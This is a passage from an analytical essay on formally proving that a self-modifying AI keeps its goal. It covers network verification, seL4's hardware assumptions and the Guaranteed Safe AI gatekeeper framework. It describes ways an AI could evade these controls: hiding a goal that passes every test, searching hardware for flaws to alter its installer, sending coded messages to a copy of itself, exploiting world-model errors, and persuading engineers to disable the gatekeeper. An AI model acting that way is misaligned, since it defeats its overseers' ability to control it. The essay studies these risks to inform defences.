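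A short proof about a large network would probably need the kind of complete explanation that the interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind no longer treat as their main aim, though neither team was mainly looking for proofs. Anthropic's team spent years trying to break networks down into parts that people can understand. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that a complete account has proved difficult and that the team now concentrates on safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have worked better, and Anthropic uses monitors based on them, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had already given up ambitious reverse-engineering for more practical projects, as Neel Nanda and colleagues explained a year earlier in *A Pragmatic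 Vision for Interpretability*.

### What October 2026 changed

Until October 2026, researchers had a further reason to expect verification to be slow in the worst case. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH) is the conjecture that, for some number c above 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least about 2^{cn} steps on the hardest formulas with n variables. 3-SAT is the satisfiability problem for formulas in which each condition involves three variables, as in "a or not b or c". A network can encode such a formula with only one unit per condition and two per variable, and the hardest formulas need only a fixed number of conditions per variable. ETH therefore implied that the time needed to verify the hardest networks grows exponentially with the number of units.

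Anthropic and OpenAI refuted ETH independently, both with computer-checked proofs. According to Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model discovered the core of its algorithm without human input. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm handles a formula with n variables and m conditions in time

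$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\;2^{\,O\left(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The exponent grows a little more slowly than n, which is enough to contradict the hypothesis. The exponential lower bound for networks has therefore lost its support, but it may still be true because, as Fortnow notes, refuting a hypothesis doesn't refute what people had derived from it.

Katz and colleagues' result that verification is NP-hard doesn't depend on ETH. No one knows whether any NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm, which is the P versus NP question.

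The new algorithm doesn't give a faster way to verify networks in general, either. *Subset Sum* asks whether some of n given numbers add up to a certain total. A network with two units per number can encode this question, using the given numbers as its parameters. A verifier that took less than exponential time on every network would therefore solve Subset Sum in less than exponential time. But Fortnow points out that the refutation gives no faster algorithm for Subset Sum, because translating the problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The best algorithms for it still take about 2^{n/2} steps. Translating a network's arithmetic into logic also adds many variables.

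Szeider calculated that the algorithm also gives no speedup at any realistic size. Even without constant factors, the exponent is about 0.97n at a million variables and falls to 0.1n only at around 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables. Other researchers have since found simpler refutations, including one that Cook (2026) reported at the end of November in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. None of this has yet helped the tools in the competition. They succeed when a problem is far from the worst case, and how often that happens cannot be inferred from ETH or its refutation.

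### The missing specification

With unlimited computing power, a verifier could settle every problem in the competition and similar problems about networks of any size, but someone would still have to state the property to be proved.

Every property in the table has the form "if the input lies in this set, the output lies in that one." A few other properties in the competition come closer to a lasting guarantee. One group concerns small controllers for systems described by two to six numbers. The verifier has to show that if the system is in a safe state now, it will be in one at the next step. By induction, a system that starts in a safe state then stays safe forever. The winner settled all 12 of these problems, and the property held in six. Such a proof needs an exact model of how the system moves. Like the installer's proofs about the cap of 500, it doesn't establish what the controller's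 goal is.

"This network has goal G" is hard to define formally. One definition requires the network to always choose the best action according to G. This works for a simple version of the reservoir program, because the right decision is to hold the water whenever the flood risk is below 43%. But no real system is perfect, and a definition that allows for mistakes has to distinguish a mistake from a different goal. Under another definition, a network has the goal that best explains its behaviour, but too many goals qualify. A utility function that gives every outcome the same score is consistent with any behaviour, and a system that pursues G perfectly acts exactly like one that has the opposite goal and always chooses the worst action by that standard.

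A third unit in the small network shows the difficulty:

$$y = 100\max(0,\,x-2) - 100\max(0,\,x-6) - 400\max(0,\,x-9)$$

This network behaves like the old one up to nine metres. Above that it starts to close the gates, and at ten metres, with the reservoir about to overflow, it releases nothing. It still never releases more than 500, so the proof holds, and it also passes every test if the water never rose above nine metres in the twenty years of records. Perhaps it treats a reading of ten metres as a sign of a broken gauge and still "wants" to prevent floods, or perhaps it "wants" to store as much water as possible. Both descriptions fit the same formula, and for a network of three units the difference means nothing. For an AGI it would matter a great deal, because an AGI that fit the first description would respond very differently to a repaired gauge than one that fit the second. The definition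 would therefore have to refer to what happens inside the network, such as what it represents and which of its representations guide its choices. Nobody has a formal definition of these terms that a verifier could apply to a large model.

Instead of using G, a designer could try comparing each successor with its predecessor. The competition's new specification language, VNN-LIB 2.0, allows properties that involve more than one network, so the engineers could use a verifier to try to prove that the new network's order never differs from the old one's by more than 10. This is the kind of theorem Goertzel asked for, with distance measured by behaviour. The engineers would have to prove it again after every round of training, because training changes the parameters. The proof may also become harder even if the behaviour stays the same. One of the competition's problem sets includes networks that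 a program had rewritten to be harder to verify without changing what they do, and PyRAT, the third-placed tool, settled only 78% of that set. Small differences between successive networks can also add up, as in Goertzel's moderated goal evolution, unless the verifier also compares each new network with the first.

For gate orders, a small difference in the number has a small effect on the valley. With a language model, one extra "not" can reverse an instruction, and two answers with no words in common may serve the same purpose. A more capable successor is also supposed to answer differently from its predecessor. To tell which differences leave the goal intact, the verifier would need the definition of "has goal G" that the comparison was meant to avoid.

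## The seL4 kernel: what a proof about running software assumes of the hardware

A proof about a neural network treats the network as a formula. At the reservoir, a physical computer evaluates that formula while also running an operating system and other programs, and an error in any of these could open the gates regardless of the formula's output. The best-documented attempt to extend a proof to running software is seL4, an operating-system *kernel*. A kernel is the program that has full control of the processor and decides which other programs may use which parts of memory. Researchers in Sydney finished a machine-checked proof of seL4's correctness in July 2009 and have extended it since.

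### From the specification to the machine code

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes the seL4 kernel at four levels of detail. The highest level, the abstract specification, defines the effect of every request a program can make. The lower levels are a detailed design, the C code and the machine code that the processor runs. The team proved *refinement* between each neighbouring pair, which means that the lower level never does anything the upper level doesn't allow. Most properties that hold for the abstract specification therefore also hold for the machine code.

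According to Trustworthy Systems, the team's research group, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof covered 7,500 of them. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each line of code. By 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines, and the work had taken about 31 person-years:

| Work | What it established | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the kernel | | 2.2 |
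| Proof tools and formal models | | 9.5 |
| First refinement proof | The design does only what the specification allows | 8 |
| Second refinement proof | The C code does only what the design allows | 3 |
| Binary verification | The machine code does only what the C code allows | 2 |
| Integrity | No program can change data without permission | 0.6 |
| Confidentiality | No program can learn another's data without permission | 3.4 |
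| Other proofs | A faster way to pass messages is correct, and so is a model for setting up systems | 2.4 |

Integrity took little work to prove, because if the specification has it, refinement ensures that the code does too. Confidentiality was harder to prove. Suppose the specification lets the kernel run either of two waiting programs next. A kernel that picks the first program when some secret bit is 1, and the second when it is 0, obeys the specification but still reveals the bit. The team therefore had to remove such choices from the specification, which took a year and a half of work. A specification of an AI's goal would have the same gap wherever it left choices open. If the reservoir program may release any amount between 100 and 200 on a calm day, a successor could choose amounts that serve a purpose of its own without breaking a rule.

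The reservoir's engineers planned a small installer that accepts only proved controllers, and they assumed that no controller could alter the installer. If they ran both on seL4 and set up the permissions correctly, that assumption would follow from the integrity theorem, however clever the controller was. The same arrangement could protect a stored goal.

seL4 also changes over time, although people make the changes. After each one, a computer rechecks the proofs and the team repairs those that no longer work. Small optimisations that took a day to write took two or three days to verify, and one large one took five months.

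Tests and student projects had found 16 defects in seL4's C code before the team began to verify it in earnest, and the proof then uncovered another 144. In more than 15 years of use since then, the seL4 project has recorded no functional defect in the verified code, but it has found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the parts where the proof relied on assumptions about the hardware.

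### What the team took for granted

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives the remaining assumptions:

- A few hundred lines of assembly code, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct.
- The processor and memory behave as the formal model predicts, nobody has tampered with them, and they stay within their operating conditions.
- The kernel manages the caches correctly. These are small, fast memories that hold copies of recently used data. The same goes for the table in which the processor looks up memory addresses.
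- About 1,200 lines of boot code load the kernel properly and leave it in a consistent state.
- The team thought of every condition that keeps the kernel's own view of memory consistent. The proof checker would not have noticed a missing one.
- No device other than the processor writes directly to memory, or every device that does so behaves well.
- For confidentiality only, the hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow. The team knows that this is false, so the theorem covers only the channels in the model.

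The proofs also assume that the logic is consistent and that the proof checker worked correctly, but the seL4 team considers the assumptions about the machine much more likely to cause problems.

The assumption about devices is a problem for an AI because large neural networks run on graphics processors and similar chips, which normally write directly to main memory. The project also lists the multicore version of seL4 as unverified, and people have found defects in that version. A proof for the machines that run a frontier model would therefore have to cover much more than the 2009 proof did.

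Klein and colleagues discovered a false assumption in their formal model when one of their own development boards kept sending interrupts, which are signals for the processor to stop and handle an event, even after the kernel had switched them off. According to the model, this could not happen, so the code that handled such interrupts would never run and should have been removed. People noticed the problem and could correct the model, but a self-improving system that trusted it could prove that the code was useless and delete it to save memory.

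### Timing leaks and disturbed memory cells

Since 2009, researchers have found that ordinary chips break such assumptions in more serious ways. A processor reads data faster when the data is already in a cache. If two programs share the cache, one can time its own reads to work out which addresses the other has used, and sometimes recover a secret key. The Meltdown and Spectre attacks, made public in 2018, exploit the fact that processors run some instructions before determining whether they should. If the instructions should not have run, the processor discards their results but leaves traces in the cache. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes protection against timing leaks as ongoing work on the kernel.

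A program can also cause memory errors deliberately. Memory chips store bits as electric charges in rows of cells. When a program accesses the same rows many thousands of times in a fraction of a second, neighbouring rows can lose charge and some of their bits flip. Researchers demonstrated this effect, known as Rowhammer, on many ordinary chips in 2014. It lets a program change memory that it has no permission to touch, even though each access it makes is allowed.

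Disturbed memory cells threaten goal preservation more than timing leaks do, because a flipped bit can change the goal directly. A timing leak reveals data but doesn't alter it, so it can harm a goal only indirectly, for example by exposing the password that protects the installer.

Yudkowsky wanted to confine his proof to the inside of a processor because events there are highly deterministic. seL4's record supports this approach for ordinary software, since the verified code has done what the proof predicted for over 15 years. But even a perfectly deterministic chip can differ from the proof's model of it, as the cache attacks show. The model must be accurate for every program that might run, whereas manufacturers test their chips mostly on the kinds of programs that people write. A system that rewrites its own code for speed might produce a pattern of memory accesses that nobody has tried.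 In the installer scheme, the program that proposes new controllers is also untrusted, and it may have a reason to look for such patterns. So a processor is probably deterministic enough for a proof about an AI that leaves the hardware alone, but the case is much weaker for an AI that searches the hardware for flaws.

### Random faults and majority votes

Some faults have nothing to do with the software. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in any memory, and seL4's proofs no longer apply when that happens. Engineers deal with random faults by keeping several copies. Suppose the reservoir's computers hold three copies of the goal, compare them every hour, and replace any copy that differs from the other two. If each copy has a chance p of one in a million of being corrupted in a given hour, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only if at least two copies fail in the same hour:

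$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3 \;\approx\; 3p^2 \;=\; 3\times 10^{-12}$$

The answer is very different if some faults affect all the copies at once. A power surge, a chip design error, or a bad instruction that every computer executes could cause such a fault. The last column of the table assumes that the chance of a shared fault is one in a billion per hour, or about once every 114,000 years on average.

| Copies | Wrong majority in one hour, independent faults | In a billion hours, independent faults | In a billion hours, with shared faults |
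|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | Practically certain | Practically certain |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 0.3% | 63% |
| 5 | 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.000001% | 63% |

Going from three copies to five enormously reduces the risk from independent faults but not the risk from shared ones. The comparisons must also be frequent. If the computers compared the copies only every 1,000 hours, each of the three copies would have about a 0.1% chance of being corrupted between comparisons. Even without shared faults, the chance of a wrong majority at some point in the billion hours would rise from 0.3% to about 95%.

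Rowhammer complicates this calculation because its faults depend on the software. Three computers running the same program also hammer the same memory rows at the same time. Running copies on separate machines still helps, because the weak cells usually differ from chip to chip, but we can't simply multiply the probabilities of failure.

### Could a goal last for millions of years?

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argued, partly from error correction, that AGI would make it feasible to build AGI-run institutions that keep their goals unchanged for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They did not claim that people will build them.

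The first part of the argument is about information. AGI would allow an institution to store its goal as a complete mind, which could answer questions that nobody had thought of when the goal was set. Redundant copies would protect that mind from small faults. Redundancy would also protect computations if several machines carried out each part and passed on the most common result. A computation of w steps would then take about w log w steps, a moderate increase. Copies in many distant places would guard against fires and earthquakes, so only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy the goal.

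This requires that the machines store discrete numbers, as nearly all AI systems do, and that small faults are independent. The rest of the argument depends on much stronger conditions. People must first know how to give an AGI the goal they intend, at least for systems of about human ability. To last for millions of years, the institution also needs military and economic power that nobody can challenge, and it must not meet a stronger alien civilisation.

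Finnveden and colleagues call the parts of their argument about storing information and fending off rivals solid. They are less sure that the AI systems would keep *wanting* to pursue the goal, and they say they can't identify and exclude every possible source of drift. Their argument therefore makes lasting goals plausible without proving that any particular system would have them. It also sets aside the hardest case in Goertzel's question, because their institution needs only human-level systems and could forbid more capable ones.

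### The stored goal and what it comes to mean

Error correction guarantees that a computer stores data correctly and runs its programs correctly, but a system's goal can still change as a result of correctly processing something new. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an AGI has to keep learning, and that its goal may not be separate from the rest of its thinking. Even if it is separate, the goal depends on concepts whose meaning can shift.

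Suppose the reservoir program's goal is to keep water out of people's homes. Forty years later, every copy of that sentence is intact, but half the people in the valley live in houses built to float. The program might treat these houses as homes standing in water and keep the river low at great expense, or treat them as boats and stop protecting them. Comparing the copies can't show which reading preserves the goal.

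Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting the original mind whenever a hard case comes up and asking it to decide. It can't have drifted in the meantime, but it has never heard of floating houses, so someone has to describe them, and the description may determine its decision. They propose starting many copies, giving each a different summary of the facts in a different order, and checking whether they agree. If the copies disagree, or if a less informed copy firmly rejects what a better informed one wants, the institution may have found drift. It can then choose an option that is safe but not the best.

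This is a sensible test, but the copies are much less independent than memory chips. They are the same mind, so an argument that misleads one will probably mislead most of the others, and adding copies won't help. Giving the copies different summaries reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because every summary has to convey the same facts. The less informed copy may also be the one that is wrong. For example, an early version of the program might reject a new flood model only because it can't understand the model.

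An institution that wants above all to prevent drift could stop investigating new ideas, or halt technological change altogether, so that no unfamiliar question ever arises. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about stability in such a stagnant world. The goal would stay close to where it started, but only trivially, as it would in a machine that stopped acting. This would not help show that a system can keep its goal while it continues to learn.

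They also propose a division of labour that fits well with seL4, in which one central mind would interpret the goal and every other system would only have to aim to follow its answers. Testing whether a system aims to follow the interpreter is simpler than testing whether it is loyal to a long list of values. A verified kernel could prevent other programs from altering the interpreter's memory, but it could not ensure that the interpreter's answers are good.

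### What a proof costs now

Up to 2009, the seL4 project spent $362 per line of code, mostly on proof. At that price, nobody could verify a system that rewrites itself every day. But AI systems have made proofs much cheaper. Anthropic reports that its model Claude, working largely on its own, produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. It wrote 13 million lines in the language of the proof checker Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

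AI can also do much of the work that the seL4 team did by hand. A system described in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a test set drawn from seL4. People had already stated those theorems, and stating them is a large part of the work, because 80% of the effort in the first refinement proof went into finding and proving properties that always hold in the kernel.

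The saving is easier to see for new software. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, reports that the computer scientist Ilya Sergey verified a safety checker for the programming language Move in 27 working days with Claude's help. Without AI, it would have taken an estimated five to six months. Claude handled repairs and routine cases, but Sergey had to come up with the new proof strategies.

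In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The Russian technology site OpenNET (2026), in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof. A typical program had 18,000 machine instructions and needed 600,000 lines of proof. The proofs rule out memory errors for every input of up to 64 megabytes. The libraries came with tests that feed a program random data and watch for crashes, and software could turn those tests into statements to prove, so nobody had to write 123 new specifications. This works for "never crashes", which means much the same thing for every program, but no comparable set of tests exists for whether a system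 still has its original goal.

The compiled code was for RISC-V processors, whereas most personal computers and servers use the more complicated x86 design. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof that covers a complete x86 program running under Linux. AI models wrote the proof with guidance from human experts. A proof about the machine code removes the need to trust the compiler, but it still needs a model of the processor, so the problems with caches and disturbed cells remain.

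The security of the messaging app Signal was harder to verify. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used a team of AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove, for example, that an attacker who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. Lean accepted a proof only if it established the approved specification. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proofs cover a small program for one-to-one sessions built on Signal's code, not the whole library.

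The prover agents worked without help, but people guided the agent that wrote the specification. That specification and the model of the processor total about 26,000 lines, which people have to trust because no proof checks them. This is 0.4% of the length of the proof but three times the length of seL4's C code. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude from such projects in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing what to prove and how to model the system. They work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but the projects support their conclusion.

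This shift suits a self-modifying system in one respect. If every version has to satisfy the same specification, people need to examine it only once, and software can write and check the proofs for all later changes. People would have to examine the specification again whenever a change required new definitions, for example when the system moved to a new type of processor or had to decide whether a floating house is a home.

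## Guaranteed Safe AI: proofs that need a model of the world

A proof about a kernel covers events inside a computer. To prove that the valley will stay dry, the reservoir's engineers would also need a mathematical description of the river, the rain and the dam. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed a general framework for such proofs. Its 17 authors include Omohundro and two of the best-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

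A *guaranteed safe* system is an AI with a numerical safety guarantee that rests on three parts. The *world model* describes how the world responds to the AI's actions. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces evidence that the AI meets the specification in every world the model allows. In symbols, the first two are

$$m: S\times A\to \mathcal P\big(\Delta(O\times S)\big),\qquad \varphi(\pi,m)\in[0,1]$$

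Given a state of the world from S and an action from A, the model m returns a set of probability distributions over the AI's next observation (in O) and the next state. It returns a set rather than a single distribution because people often know what can happen without knowing how likely it is. The specification φ gives each policy π a score in that model, such as the chance of a flood, and the verifier calculates or bounds the score. The guarantee has to hold for every distribution in the set.

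Dalrymple and colleagues consider testing too weak for dangerous systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users got around its safety rules within a day of its release. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better engineering theory later brought failures below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a good argument for theory, but bridge engineers relied mostly on calculations and safety margins, not formal proofs.

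### One day at the reservoir

Suppose that a flow of 1,000 cubic metres a second, kept up for an hour, changes the water level by one metre. If h is the level, q the inflow and u the release, then an hour later the level is

$$h' = h + \frac{q-u}{1000}$$

The engineers' world model consists of this equation and the assumption that, in any hour, the river's inflow can take any value up to 600 and has at most a one-in-a-million chance of going higher.

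Their specification requires a probability of at least 99.99% that, over the next 24 hours, the water level stays at or below ten metres, where the dam overflows, and the release never exceeds 500.

The AI proposes a release for each hour, and the verifier uses the model to calculate the highest level the water could reach. If the level is now seven metres and the AI proposes releasing 400 all day, the water could rise by 0.2 metres an hour and reach 11.8 metres, so the verifier rejects the plan. Releasing 500 all day could bring the level to 9.4 metres at most. The chance that the inflow exceeds 600 in any of the 24 hours is no more than 0.0024%, so this plan passes. A *gatekeeper* program lets only accepted plans reach the gates.

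The accepted plan has a flaw. If the level has reached 9.4 metres by the next morning, another day at 500 could raise it to 11.8, and no plan will pass. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI for a limited period and switching to a safe mode if it fails the next check, but there may be no safe mode left for a reservoir in a flood.

The verifier should therefore also require that each plan leave the backup controller able to cope. Suppose a storm lasts at most 40 hours and the inflow is otherwise at most 500. The engineers can then track the sum

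$$B = h + 0.1 \times \text{(hours the storm can still last)}$$

If the backup controller releases 500, the level rises by at most 0.1 in each hour of the storm, while the second term falls by 0.1. So B never increases, and if it starts at ten or below, the dam won't overflow during that storm. For a 40-hour storm, this means the reservoir has to start at six metres or lower. B is an example of a *barrier function*, a quantity that can't rise past some limit, which guarantees that the system stays out of danger.

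### Grades of rigour

The framework covers much weaker guarantees than this one. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Part | Lowest levels | Middle levels | Highest levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | No model, or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Learned models of cause and effect, tested against human-made ones or fully audited by experts | Models proved to follow from physical law, or a specification that holds in every possible world |
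| Specification (0–7) | None, a panel of human judges, or plain-language rules that an opaque AI interprets | Formal rules for limited properties, some with learned definitions of human concepts | Formal rules for comprehensive safety, or for everything people might want in any context |
| Verifier (0–10) | No guarantee, or ordinary tests | Automated searches for failures, some of which would eventually cover every input | A known rate of coverage, a sound bound on the chance of failure, or a proof short enough for people to check |

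They think a strong guarantee requires a verifier at level 8 or above. The reservoir's verifier is at level 9 because it gives a sound bound. The world model is at level 3 if hydrologists have audited it, and the specification is also at level 3.

The wrapper reduces every order above 500 to 500. This cap holds whatever the river does, so the wrapper reaches level 5 for the world model, but it doesn't guarantee anything about what happens in the valley.

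### Actions in place of goals

The verifier checks 24 numbers against a model of the water and needs no information about the AI's goal. This avoids the problem of defining a neural network's goal. Even an AI that aimed to flood the valley could get a plan accepted only if the plan kept the valley dry in every case the model allows. Dalrymple and colleagues make no assumption about how engineers built the AI, which can remain impossible to interpret. They also argue that a world model may be much easier to understand than a network that acts well in that world, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a strong chess program.

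Goertzel asked for a proof that the goal G(t) stays near G(0). The framework instead keeps the specification fixed and lets G(t) change without limit. The AI may rewrite itself any number of times, as long as every version has to submit its plans to the same gatekeeper.

The AI's goal still matters within the limits that the specification sets. At seven metres, about 10⁴³ plans with whole-number releases would pass the 24-hour check, and the AI could choose the one that kills the most fish. It could also use its choice to send a coded message of about 143 bits a day, perhaps to a copy of itself downstream. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework paper, has proposed requiring a proof that the accepted answer is the *only* one that meets the specification. The AI could then convey at most one bit, by answering or declining to answer. This works when the engineers can define a single best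 plan, but they then have to write down everything they care about, such as the survival of the fish.

### "The only path"

Eight months before the framework paper, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, made the stronger claim that building AGIs that provably satisfy human requirements is "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI". Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The paper also proposes extending the proofs to the machines that would carry out an AI's instructions. For example, powerful chips would run only certified programs, and DNA synthesisers would not make certain pathogens.

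Tegmark and Omohundro distinguish a world that merely turns out to be safe from one that people are extremely confident is safe. Read literally, their claim is nearly true by definition, because only a proof gives the kind of guarantee they have in mind. It doesn't follow that AGI without a proof would escape control.

Omohundro later defended the claim with Gödel's completeness theorem, arguing that if a system has a safety property, a formal proof of it exists. This misuses the theorem, which covers only statements true in every world the axioms allow. The reservoir may be safe in our world but unsafe in another that fits the same axioms. Rice's theorem also implies that, in any sound formal system, some safe programs have no safety proof. Omohundro's practical argument is better. He thinks a complex system facing a very capable attacker is unlikely to be safe by accident, so people should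 design systems whose safety is easy to prove.

### When physics changes

Goertzel argued in his 2010 essay that a proof about a real machine depends on our current understanding of physics. That understanding has changed radically before, and the proof might become irrelevant the next time it changes. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats this argument to support its view that even if an AI were safe, nobody could prove it.

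Omohundro's reply relies on the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity already cover everything in ordinary human experience. These laws should hold away from black holes and the early universe, at energies below about 10¹¹ electronvolts. A chemical bond involves fewer than ten electronvolts. If so, new physics would matter only in conditions that hardly ever arise on Earth. One reader pointed out that cosmic rays sometimes exceed the limit, and Omohundro answered that an attacker would find such particles extremely hard to produce. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the specification can forbid the AI from moving a system out of the conditions in which the theory is known to be accurate.

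Omohundro's argument is stronger. When physicists replace a theory, the new one has to reproduce the old one's successful predictions. For water flowing at ten metres a second, relativity changes Newton's figure for the kinetic energy by less than one part in 10¹⁵, which is smaller than any dam's safety margin.

But nobody derives the behaviour of a reservoir from the Standard Model. Engineers use approximations for friction, turbulence and materials, many of which they fit to measurements. The reader who brought up cosmic rays also pointed out that people might never notice if turbulence conflicted with the Standard Model, because they can't calculate what the theory predicts for it. Attacks on memory chips worked because the engineers' simplified model of the chip was wrong, and they required no new physics.

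A proof can avoid some of this by relying on general laws. Omohundro's example is a weight on a spring, whose energy stays constant, so we can bound its motion forever without simulating it. The reservoir proof uses the fact that water doesn't appear from nowhere, which new physics is unlikely to overturn. Its other premise, that the inflow almost never exceeds 600, comes from weather records and is much more likely to fail.

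### Biology, society and missing measurements

Andrew Dickson, a critic of both papers, argued in 2024 that the serious threats from AI involve systems for which no complete set of rules exists. In one of the framework paper's examples, an AI must show that the risk of harm from each DNA sequence it would make is below some bound. Dickson thought that predicting exactly how a new virus affects people would require simulating the whole body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated a single very simple cell, made of two billion atoms, for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

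Ammann answered that a guarantee doesn't need an exact prediction. It can use a *sound overapproximation*, which is a model that allows everything that can happen and perhaps much that can't. To show that a virus can't infect people, a verifier could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair lets the virus in, it isn't infectious. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable if safety comes first. Omohundro proposed a simpler approach, in which the machine would make only sequences that a biosafety board had approved and signed. The proof would show that nobody can get around the signature.

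Both replies make the problem much smaller, but they prove less. Ammann's test covers infection by a virus but not Dickson's other example, in which someone inserts a harmful sequence directly into human cells. Omohundro's proof shows only that the machine obeys the board, and the board's members may be wrong about a sequence.

Dickson's second objection was that even perfect laws predict nothing unless people know the present state of the system. Recording that state can take a lot of data. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes. Ammann replied that the model can also allow for uncertainty about the present state. If the reservoir's gauge reads 7 metres and is accurate to within 0.1 metres, the verifier assumes a level of 7.1 metres. The highest possible level under the accepted plan then becomes 9.5 metres, which still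 passes.

This reply works for systems in which small errors stay small, such as the reservoir level, but not for systems in which they grow, such as the weather. If the uncertainty about some quantity doubles every day, an error of a millimetre grows to a metre in ten days. The set of possible futures soon includes nearly everything, so the guarantee is still true but rules out almost nothing.

Ammann largely conceded the point for society. Guaranteed safe AI suits electricity grids and supply chains, but not problems that depend on what individual people do, and Ammann doesn't consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended to specify. One critic, who attended the workshop where the paper took shape, complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but frontier AI to argue that it is necessary. The complaint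 seems fair to me for AGI, which by definition would be competent in most domains, including those that involve talking to people.

### A problem solved or a problem moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, made a more general objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. The objection is that when a proof relies on a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches the world. On this view, the framework only moves the problem, and people would do better to study the threats directly.

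Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated this. They argue that every safety method depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so that regulators and the public can challenge them. Moving a problem into the world model can also make it easier. At the reservoir, whether an AI's plan will flood the valley becomes a question of how much water the river can bring, which hydrologists know how to study. Nobody has found a similar replacement for the question of whether a chatbot's advice will do harm.

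They also argue that an AI would be a serious danger only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would require accurate models of the world to exist. This inference is weaker than it looks because an attacker's model only has to be accurate about one route to success, whereas the verifier's has to be accurate about every route.

As a further safeguard, a monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand over to a backup controller when they disagree. The guarantee is only that the valley stays dry if the model is right, and the monitor checks whether it is. Monitoring is therefore useful even with a guarantee, although the critic from the workshop thought a real guarantee would make it pointless. It can only help when the error shows up early enough. If a gauge reads an inflow of 650, the engineers have some hours to act, but a cracked dam may not give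 them that long.

### A world that contains the AI

People change their behaviour in response to an AI. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that once drivers are used to self-driving cars, they may become more aggressive around them, so a million safe miles may be weak evidence that the next million will be safe.

Suppose that much of the reservoir's inflow comes through another dam upstream. For twenty years, the upstream operators never released enough to push the inflow above 600. Then they notice that the new AI always makes room before a storm. Because they can count on that, they start to keep their own reservoir fuller and release more at the last moment, which pushes the inflow above 600.

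The engineers could instead allow for anything the upstream dam could release, and raise the limit to 900. But then the level could rise by 9.6 metres in a day even with 500 going out, and no plan would pass unless the reservoir was almost empty. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling people in this way, because an accurate and detailed model of human behaviour would itself be an AGI. This kind of model keeps the guarantee sound, but the system can lose most of its usefulness.

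The AI may also look for errors in the model. Suppose the model is wrong about one plan in a million. An AI that picked plans at random would rarely choose one of these. But ten million plans that pass the check would include about ten such errors, and an AI that understood the river better than the engineers could find them. One reader made the same point about design rules in reply to Omohundro's praise of bridge-building. The rules produce safe bridges when the designer wants the bridge to stand, but a designer who wanted it to fall could probably follow every rule and still design one that collapses.

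The definition of guaranteed safe AI requires the world model to cover all of the AI's effects that bear on the specification. If the AI also writes a few lines to explain each plan, those lines count as an action, because they might persuade an engineer to switch off the gatekeeper. A verifier can't check them without a model of the engineer, so the safest design outputs only the 24 numbers. The gatekeeper also wouldn't constrain an AI that gained control of machinery elsewhere. Omohundro accepted that AIs hiding outside the verified infrastructure could be a huge problem, and had no full answer.

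Over a long period, the world model has to change. As forests upstream burn down and the climate shifts, 600 stops being the right limit. No proof can establish the new limit, because it depends on evidence about the river. If someone wrongly lowers the limit to 400, the gatekeeper will accept plans that flood the valley, even though the specification hasn't changed. For this kind of system, errors in updating the model are as dangerous as a drifting goal would be for a system without a gatekeeper.

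### A million decisions

In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step. If a policy is proved safe in the model for n steps, the probability that it is safe in reality is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each decision carries an independent one-in-a-million risk, the chance of at least one failure in a million decisions can reach 63%, the same as for a million self-modifications at that risk. Keeping that chance to 1% requires a risk of about 10⁻⁸ per decision.

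| Risk per decision | 1,000 decisions | 1 million decisions | 1 billion decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
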